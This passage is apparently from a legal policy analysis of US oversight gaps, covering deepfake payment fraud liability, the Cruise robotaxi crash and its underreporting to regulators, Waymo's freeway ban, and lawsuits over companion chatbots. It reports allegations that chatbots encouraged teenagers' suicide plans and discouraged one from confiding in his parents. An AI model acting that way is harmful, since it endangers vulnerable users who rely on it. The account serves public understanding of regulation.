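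The FTC's argument about the missing facts was stronger than its argument about pencils. A pencil does not invent a customer's experience with a product. Section 5 covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury, so the agency did not need to wait for a victim. But it did need evidence that thousands of generated reviews were likely to cause harm, and the number of reviews alone was weak evidence.

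Voice and video cloning tools also have legitimate uses, such as dubbing films and restoring speech to people who have lost it. A developer would probably not face FTC action unless it knew, or should have known, that a particular customer was using its tool for fraud. A company that advertised its product as a way to fool a bank's voice check would face action. One that kept serving a subscriber after repeated fraud reports might too.

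This is nearly the same test as in the abandoned supplier clause. The FTC said in 2024 that the clause would not change what was legal, and its Rytr order supports that. The clause would mainly have made suppliers easier to penalize. No court ruled on the Rytr dispute, so a later FTC could return to the broader theory, and state attorneys general can still try it under their own laws.

Ferguson's recent comments about AI agents fit with his dissent. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him arguing in September 2026 that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He was warning companies that they are responsible for their own agents. By the same reasoning, the fraudster who used the tool is responsible for a deepfake.

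### The meeting platform or phone line

If the Chicago employee had received a phone call, the FCC could have applied its rules on artificial voices and false caller ID, but those rules do not cover online video meetings. The company that hosts the meeting has usually made no false claim to the victim, and it could invoke Section 230 if someone sued it over what the fake participants said.

The FTC is looking at platforms again, but only at their advertising. In September 2026, it announced that it might extend the impersonation rule to platforms whose ad systems promote scams (FTC, 2026). Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency's complaint that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

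The argument is stronger than the one against Rytr, because a platform that selects likely buyers for a fake investment ad helps distribute the scam and earns money from it. However, the FTC has not proposed specific text. It took comments until November 30, and a final rule is probably years away. Such a rule would help people who respond to a deepfake celebrity's investment ad, but not a company whose employee receives a private invitation to a meeting.

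### Regulation E and personal accounts

The sending bank's liability depends first on whether the account was personal. For personal accounts, the main protection is Regulation E, a CFPB rule under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It limits a customer's liability for unauthorized electronic transfers, including debit card payments and transfers through apps such as Zelle.

An unauthorized transfer is one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority", according to the definition quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*. The consumer must also have received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access.

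According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, that exclusion does not apply when a thief tricks a customer into revealing login details, for example by pretending to call from the bank. A payment the thief makes with those details is still unauthorized. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) points out that the customer keeps this protection even after acting negligently.

The customer loses this protection if the same caller persuades her to make the payment herself. Bankers Compliance advises banks that a customer who presses "send" has authorized the transfer, "whether they were tricked or not".

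In this example, a fraudster seeks an $8,000 payment through a bank's app by cloning the voice of a customer's banker and telling the customer that her savings are in danger.

| What happens next | Most the customer can lose | Bank's share |
|---|---|---|
| She reads out her login code, the fraudster takes $8,000 at once, and she reports it the next day | $50 | $7,950 |
| She realizes her code is stolen but waits eight days to report it. The fraudster takes $3,000 on the first day and $5,000 on the seventh | $500 | $7,500 |
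| She sends the $8,000 herself to a "safe" account that the fraudster controls | $8,000 | $0 |

The second row applies only if the bank can show that a prompt report would have stopped the later payment. Otherwise, her limit stays at $50. If she fails to report a theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can lose more, because the cap does not apply to some later transfers.

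The fraudster told the same lie in every row. A bank can defend the distinction by arguing that it is responsible for checking a customer's identity but cannot know why a genuine customer wants to pay someone. But the result is odd. The customer loses $7,950 less if she reads out a secret code that the bank has told her never to share than if she moves money on what seems to be the bank's own advice, even though sharing the code is arguably more careless.

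Payment companies can promise more than the law requires. Since 2023 Zelle's rules have required banks to refund some victims of imposters. The CFPB sued Zelle's operator and three large banks in December 2024, alleging they had failed to protect customers from fraud, but it dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general sued the operator that August.

Regulation E also excludes most bank wires, even from personal accounts. In the New York attorney general's case against Citibank, a federal judge ruled in January 2025 that the underlying statute can still apply when a thief orders a wire through a customer's online account. Banks dispute that interpretation, and it would not help a customer who ordered the wire herself.

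### Company wires

Regulation E would not protect the Chicago firm, because it covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The firm's wires come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial payments that every state has adopted. Courts apply Article 4A when companies and banks sue each other, and no federal agency enforces it for the customer.

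Under Article 4A, a company is responsible for payments it authorized. Arup's employee was allowed to send money and did so, and a fraudster's lie does not undo that authority. If the same fraud happened in Chicago, the firm would normally bear the $25.6 million loss, less whatever it recovered or its insurer paid.

If hackers had stolen the employee's login and ordered the wires themselves, who bore the loss would depend on the bank's security procedure. A bank and its customer agree on this procedure for checking payment orders, such as a code from a separate device or a call to a second employee. The bank could leave the company with the loss if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. If the bank skipped the agreed call, it would have to refund the $25.6 million with interest.

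A company can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through the company's staff, agents or systems, but this is difficult to prove. So while a consumer's loss can drop from $8,000 to $50 because a thief made the payment, a company can lose the full amount whether or not a thief made it.

The drafters assumed that companies could negotiate procedures and bear more risk than households. This assumption is reasonable for a firm like Arup, which can require a second approval and a call to a known number before any large transfer, but less so for a small business that accepts whatever its bank offers.

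### The receiving account and FinCEN's alert

A fraudster needs an account to receive the money, and deepfakes can help open one. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, warned about this on November 13, 2024. FinCEN (2024) wrote that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Many of the reports described altered or invented identity documents.

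Criminals had used such documents to open accounts, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. FinCEN also mentioned impersonation of executives and cited press coverage of the $25 million video call.

The alert lists warning signs. A new customer's photo may not match his stated age, or may appear in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. He may claim repeated technical problems during a live video check, or use software that plays a recording in place of the live webcam video. A new account may also receive money and immediately send it to a foreign bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. FinCEN asked banks to put the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in their reports so that it could find related cases.

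Suspicious activity reports are more useful for tracing fraud networks than for stopping or recovering a particular payment. A bank generally has 30 days to file one after it detects suspicious activity, and it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Filing it does not freeze the account. A fraud like the one against Arup, which involved 15 transfers over about a week, could be over before a report was due.

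A victim who sues the receiving bank also faces a difficult test under Article 4A. The bank may rely on the account number in a payment order even if the name belongs to someone else, unless it actually knows about the mismatch. Studco, a building supplier, lost about $559,000 after fraudsters sent it false payment details, and a trial court ordered the receiving credit union to repay it. In March 2025 a federal appeals court reversed that judgment because Studco had not proved that the credit union actually knew about the mismatch. The rule gives banks little reason to compare names, because a bank that finds a mismatch could become liable.

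### Reporting the crime and counting the losses

The firm's best chance of getting money back would be to call its bank and the FBI immediately. The FBI can ask banks to hold funds that the fraudsters have not yet transferred elsewhere. In 2024 its recovery team froze about $562 million of the $848 million at stake in the cases it took, or 66%. That rate does not apply to fraud in general, because the team takes cases in which the money might still be stopped.

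Nobody knows how much Americans lose to deepfakes. For 2024, the year of the Arup fraud, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime. About $2.8 billion of that came from "business email compromise", in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. That category would include both the Arup fraud and frauds that used only an ordinary fake email, and the FBI did not report deepfakes separately that year.

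The FTC counted $12.5 billion in consumer fraud losses for 2024. Its database includes some of the FBI's complaints, so its total cannot be added to the FBI's. Both totals depend on victims reporting their losses, and many don't because they are embarrassed or expect nothing to come of it. Victims also often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned or the caller was a good mimic.

### Whether banks or toolmakers should pay

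Banks would have a reason to stop more fraud if they had to refund deceived customers. They can delay an unusual payment, warn the customer, or refuse to open a doubtful account, and they can spread the remaining losses across all their customers. A pensioner who hears a fake of her grandson's voice can do much less to prevent or absorb the loss. In 2024 Democrats in Congress introduced a bill that would have extended consumer protection to payments that people were tricked into making and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks, but it did not pass.

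Banks object that refunds would make customers less careful, lead some to invent frauds, and force banks to delay or block more honest payments. In a case like Arup's, the sending bank also sees only a valid order from an employee who normally sends money, not the deepfake. These objections are good reasons for exceptions and limits, but they apply less to the receiving bank, which chose to open the fraudster's account and can watch the money arrive and leave.

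The case for making toolmakers pay for losses is that they can prevent some misuse cheaply. A voice cloning service can require proof of the speaker's consent, keep records of who made each clip, and close suspicious accounts. But a victim would first have to find out which tool the fraudster used, and Hong Kong police have not publicly identified the one in the Arup case. FinCEN points out that some tools are open-source, so users can alter the code and may remove the safeguards. Strict liability would fall mainly on companies that are easy to identify, while careful criminals would switch to free software. Liability for developers that ignore clear evidence of fraud is easier to justify, and existing law probably already allows it.

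Since October 2024, the United Kingdom has required banks and other payment companies to refund most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam. If the customer in the $8,000 example had sent £6,000 under these rules, she would have lost at most £100 and each bank would have paid at least £2,950.

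In the rule's first three months, payment companies returned 86% of the money lost in covered cases, according to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. This shows that the rule moves losses from customers to banks, but not that it reduces fraud. Showing a reduction would require a longer comparison and a way to account for criminals switching to payments outside the rule. The rule excludes international transfers and all but the smallest businesses, and either exclusion alone would have left Arup with nothing.

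## The Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi ran her over and stopped, then drove another 20 feet with her trapped underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled.

Three regulators had clear power over Cruise's cars, whereas no US authority is responsible for the whole of a deepfake payment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety nationwide. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cruise contacted all three within a day of the crash, but its staff did not tell any of them that the car had dragged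 the woman.

### Why the car moved again

The fullest account comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told the authorities, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the CPUC and attached Exponent's review.

At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a Nissan in the lane to its left set off on a green light. The pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. Exponent's timeline runs from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

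| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, after reaching 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either. But an attentive driver could have avoided dragging her, because they would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

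Two software errors explain the dragging. The car's response to a collision depended on where the software located the impact. The car was meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of traffic, after a side collision, which the software treated as less severe. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision and triggered a pullover.

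The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it could have kept searching for a place to stop for up to 100 feet.

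### What Cruise knew the next morning

That night a contractor photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had traveled after the impact. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an internal chat that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees had received this information before the company first met with authorities. By 6:28 a.m. they also had a 45-second video of the dragging.

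Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories, which blamed their car and left out the Nissan. They showed reporters a shorter video that ended at the impact. The communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely right after hitting the woman, hours after its senior members learned this was false.

Cruise chose to play the full video for the authorities and wait for questions. Staff preparing to meet NHTSA expected to be asked about the dragging, which the company's deputy general counsel called the "biggest issue", according to notes from their preparation. They wrote an answer but did not plan to raise the subject themselves.

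### What each authority saw

| Authority | What Cruise showed or said on October 3 | When the authority had a clear view of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | Video over a poor connection | Unclear |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Video that cut out or stopped at the impact | Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | A video, though the two sides dispute how much of it | Cruise sent the full video on October 13 |
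| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | A phone call | Cruise sent the full video on October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, played clearly several times | During the meeting |

The DMV insists that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees recall playing the full video, but one remembers it as the DMV does, and an examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that connection problems may well have kept the DMV from seeing the end. Cruise and the CPUC also dispute whether Cruise's representative offered to show the video during their phone call. The representative said he had, but the CPUC analyst who took the call swore that he had not.

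Even with a perfect connection, officials could have missed the dragging. The video showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging was visible in one of them, after a shocking collision that had already drawn everyone's attention. Some Cruise employees recalled DMV officials looking away. Wood may also have mentioned that the car had sought a "minimal risk condition", the state's term for a safe stopped position, but that phrase does not indicate that a person was under the car. In the NHTSA meeting, according to several participants from Cruise, Wood and an official agreed that a car should not move with someone underneath it, but nobody mentioned that this car had done so.

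The afternoon meeting with city officials went differently because the video played without interruption. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved, and asked to see the video again. Two of the four Cruise employees present were also watching the full video for the first time, and both noticed the movement. Cruise could have given every agency the same facts by saying in one sentence that the car had stopped and then moved. Instead, it relied on the video, so what each agency learned depended on an internet connection and on who happened to be watching.

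Cruise's written reports to NHTSA made things worse by omitting the dragging. A 2021 NHTSA standing order required companies to report certain driverless car crashes within a day and describe the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left this largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who edited his draft did not add it. In the follow-up report, due after ten days, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on November 3. For the month before that, the agency had a video, along with two written reports that did not mention the dragging.

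The DMV did not receive a written account of this kind. Its collision form had a space for a narrative, but Cruise understood the form to cover only cars on a testing permit, and this car was operating under a commercial deployment permit. If Cruise read the rule correctly, the state asked for less detail about cars serving the public than about cars still on trial.

According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the department learned of the dragging only from another government agency, which it did not name. By then *Forbes* had also reported it, on October 6, after hearing about it from a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. The DMV asked for the full video on October 10. Three days later Cruise showed it a different recording, without the camera views that captured the movement most clearly, and uploaded the right one after officials objected. At a tense meeting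 on October 16, a DMV official said Cruise had misled the department.

The agencies could have shared information on October 3, when NHTSA and three city departments already had the facts. But no rule made notice to one agency count as notice to the others. Proposals for a single incident-reporting channel are meant to fix this weakness.

### Who could stop the cars

Federal law covers the vehicle, and state law covers its use on the road. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA can set safety standards, investigate defects and require recalls. Unlike the FDA, which reviews many medical devices before sale, NHTSA does not approve each new model before it is sold. States license drivers, and California takes a broadly similar approach to companies that run driverless cars, requiring permits that it can revoke.

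California then divides its own role between two agencies, the DMV and the CPUC. When Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, wanted to serve a larger area and use a new vehicle, the DMV approved both and the CPUC separately approved an updated passenger safety plan, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) described the two agencies' jurisdiction as overlapping and said the city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand. The city had to ask because it issued no permits itself. Its police and firefighters dealt with the crash and saw the clearest video, but they could not take Cruise's fleet off the road.

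The DMV could act fastest, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. Cruise could request a hearing within 60 days, but the request would not delay the suspension. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran in violation of the suspension. The company could still test cars with a safety driver.

NHTSA was slower, but its authority was nationwide. It opened a preliminary evaluation on October 16, covering this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians. The DMV's order did not apply in Arizona or Texas, where Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars a few days later. On November 2, Cruise filed a recall of 950 driving systems, with a software update that would have kept the car still on October 2. Cruise had already parked the cars, but the recall meant they had to be repaired before they could return to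 the road anywhere in the country.

The late notice to the DMV mattered because the same software stayed in use. On October 3, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's cars then carried passengers in San Francisco for three more weeks. The DMV might not have suspended the permits on October 3 even with all the facts, since it took 11 days to do so after receiving the full video. But until the DMV heard about the dragging, only Cruise could weigh that risk for California.

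### Penalties for the crash and for the reporting

| Authority and date | Legal ground | Outcome | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | Unsafe vehicles, and misrepresented or withheld safety information | Two permits suspended | None |
| NHTSA, November 2023 | Federal law on vehicle defects | Recall of 950 systems | None |
| CPUC, June 2024 | Incomplete information and misleading public statements | Settlement | $112,500 |
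| NHTSA, September 2024 | Crash-reporting order | Consent order | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | False record in a federal investigation | Deferred prosecution | $500,000 |

The fines total about $2.1 million, all for how Cruise reported the crash. Only the recall was purely about the crash itself, while the suspension was about both the crash and the reporting. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending each permit, one about how the cars behaved and one about Cruise's conduct, so the DMV would still have had a safety case if Cruise had been candid.

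The CPUC began its case in December 2023, accusing Cruise of withholding information for 15 days. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle, although it could have faced a fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). The final sum was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* is based on the two reports that left out the dragging. Each report clearly violated a written instruction, so the agency did not have to show that the driving software was defective or that the dragging had worsened the woman's injuries. The FCC had a similar advantage when it fined Steve Kramer for a false phone number instead of a cloned voice. NHTSA also used the reporting violation to get more safety information, requiring Cruise to report every 90 days for at least two years on its software updates, its cars' known traffic violations and how it measured the cars' safety.

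The criminal case raised the question of intent. Quinn Emanuel had found poor leadership and bad judgment, but no proof that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video the same afternoon. But the firm worked for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Two employees it interviewed had heard that a colleague was relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

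Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that does include intent. It admitted providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. If Cruise broke its agreement with prosecutors within three years, they could revive the charge. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the charge concerned the written report, while the law firm's argument rested mostly on the video. The admission also does not prove what any particular employee was thinking, since a company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial.

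Losing permission to operate, and the trust needed to get it back, cost Cruise far more than any penalty for its reports. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

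### The 2026 restriction on Waymo

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In May 2026, a Bay Area rider posted that his Waymo had driven through cones and past trucks in a closed construction zone while police chased it (SFist, 2026). Waymo paused its freeway service after several such incidents and later resumed it, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

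The problem returned on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, a DMV spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban covers both deployment and driverless testing and lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

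The DMV acted six days after the Route 101 incident, compared with 22 days after the Cruise crash. It also acted before anyone was hurt, by Waymo's account, and chose a narrower measure that left the cars running on city streets. But the Waymo case was easier, because a car in a closed construction zone is plain to see and police were at the scene of the other incident, so the state did not have to rely on the company to explain what had happened. The restriction came almost six months after the rider's post in May, and in the meantime Waymo decided for itself when to stop and restart.

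There is less evidence that the agencies have become better coordinated. The DMV's order applied only in California, as it had in 2023, and freeway rides in other states ended only because Waymo suspended them. The public learned of the restriction on November 17, six days after it took effect.

The California DMV has meanwhile announced stronger rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They require companies to report more data, give regulators more enforcement tools, and require driverless cars to leave or stay out of emergency zones. The added reporting could give the DMV the written account it lacked in 2023, if companies report honestly.

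An amendment to the federal crash-reporting order that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. The extra time could make first reports more accurate, since companies often learn more in the days after a crash. It would not have made Cruise's first report more accurate, because Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed. NHTSA may also hear of the next such crash later than it did in 2023.

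## Chatbots used for companionship and therapy

Three regulators had clear power over Cruise's cars, but no US authority has comparable power over a chatbot that people confide in. The law mostly classifies a product by what its maker designed and promised, while people use the same chatbot for homework, role-play and advice about depression. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the office that audits federal programs for Congress.

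### Four descriptions of one conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old is writing a fantasy story with a chatbot that plays one of the characters. She mentions that she feels hopeless, and the chatbot, still in character, leads her through an exercise that therapists use for depression. At least four legal descriptions could fit this exchange.

| Description | What supports it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
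| Entertainment | She and the chatbot are making up a story | Almost nobody, because the First Amendment protects fiction |
| Consumer product | A company designed the app and marketed it to the public | Courts in injury suits, the FTC and state attorneys general |
| Medical advice | The maker intends the chatbot to treat or diagnose a condition | FDA |
| Unlicensed therapy | The company offers counseling, or the character claims a license | State licensing authorities |

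More than one description can be true, and the company can influence which is easiest to prove. A notice that characters' statements are fiction supports the first description. An advertisement promising relief from depression supports the third, and if the promise is false, the FTC also has a deception case.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. She also sued Google and Character Technologies' two founders, former Google engineers whom Google had rehired. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Garcia alleged a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had sexualized conversations with her son and then encouraged him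 to take his own life. She also alleged that some characters had posed as licensed therapists.

Character Technologies expressed sympathy and pointed to new safety features. In a court motion, it argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because users have a right to receive a chatbot's words, as they do the words of a film or video game. It did not rely on Section 230 in that motion.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. She wrote that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

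Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling does not bind other courts. The distinction she drew will also be hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly part of the design, but a chatbot's tendency to agree with a despairing user is harder to classify, because it comes from the company's training choices and reaches the user only as words.

No jury considered the question. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing on January 7, 2026, showed Garcia had settled with all the defendants. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas also settled. The court papers did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), so the public does not know what the companies paid or whether they promised any changes.

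In November 2025, Character Technologies stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. It did so under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, though no court or regulator had ordered it to.

On October 12, 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It hopes to sell the business and will close the platform if it can't find a suitable buyer. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, but government enforcement cases can continue until the government tries to collect money.

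Character.AI's bankruptcy sale has brought in a court with no particular responsibility for AI. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the judge to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on whether the company could sell users' data, which may include their private conversations. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

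### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT in September 2024 as a study aid, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's plans and discouraged him from confiding in them.

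The Raines also allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, but that nobody intervened. According to the complaint, as summarized in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI's software could block requests for copyrighted material, but the company chose not to have it cut off conversations about self-harm. If the system did flag the messages, OpenAI had warning signs that neither his parents nor any authority had. A hospital that learned of the same danger would have professional duties to respond, but no comparable federal duty applied to OpenAI.

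OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, it blamed misuse of the product and cited its terms, which required parental permission for users under 18 and prohibited evading safeguards. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had struggled with suicidal thoughts long before he used it.

Adam's earlier struggles make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. The misuse defense is weaker, because product liability law generally covers uses that a maker can foresee. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A company that knows this can foresee that some distressed users will keep talking to the chatbot.

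The case is now one of twelve suits against OpenAI that the San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026 so one judge can handle their common questions (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit, finding that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The two courts could therefore disagree on whether ChatGPT is a product, a question neither appears to have finally decided.

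### How much harm and how much benefit

These deaths do not show how common such harm is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. But about 5% of US adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many users at risk of suicide, whether or not it increases that risk.

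The best evidence of benefit comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025), which tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth. Researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it.

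That is a meaningful difference, but the trial compared the chatbot with no treatment rather than with a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which would be impractical for hundreds of millions of people. The trial shows that a chatbot can help under supervision, but it does not show that ChatGPT or Character.AI helps.

The evidence on general chatbots is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks and were randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more. However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

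Neither trial could have detected an effect on suicide. At the US rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would expect 0.01 deaths among 1,000 people in four weeks. Even if a chatbot doubled or halved the risk, there would almost certainly be no suicides in a trial of this size.

Some people in crisis also report that chatbots helped them. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Like the lawsuits, these are individual accounts without a comparison group. They are still a reason to try fixing specific failures, such as ignored warnings, before banning a use that may help many people. OpenAI reports that its average teenage user spends less than 15 minutes a day chatting, but that average can include a small group who talk for hours.

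### The FTC's information orders

The FTC could get some of the missing evidence from the companies. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters and use what people tell the chatbots (FTC, 2025). The companies had 45 days to reply, according to the trade site PPC Land.

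The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes broad studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose", so it did not have to suspect a particular company of breaking the law. Under this section the agency can compel answers, but it cannot require a safer chatbot, fine a company for a dangerous one or compensate a family. To do any of those things, it would have to bring a case, usually under Section 5.

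The FTC is not known to have ordered anything in this inquiry except the information itself, and it does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes a later FTC investigation that concerns AI risks more broadly.

The FTC's easiest Section 5 case would be against a company whose character claims to be a licensed psychologist, since that claim is false and concerns health. A case over a chatbot's excessive agreement with users would be harder, because the FTC would have to meet the unfairness test, which includes weighing the injury against the benefits. Researchers have only begun to collect the evidence for that.

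### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

The FDA can review a mental health chatbot before sale only if its intended use makes it a medical device. Consider three companies that sell an identical chatbot:

- One advertises that it treats depression. Its chatbot is a device.
- Another offers help with relaxation and everyday stress. It probably falls under an exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to treating disease.
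- The last sells a general assistant that answers questions on any subject. With no medical claim, the FDA has no obvious starting point.

The exemption at issue for Epic's sepsis model would not help the first company, because it covers advice to health professionals, not to patients.

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should evaluate generative AI devices for mental health. The committee first discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then variations including sale without a prescription and use by children. The committee can advise the FDA but cannot approve a product, order a recall or extend the agency's jurisdiction.

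A year later the FDA still had not authorized any AI chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO. Two companies had advertised a designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee authorization. The FDA could order an unauthorized therapy device off the market, yet it does not appear to have used that power against any major general-purpose chatbot.

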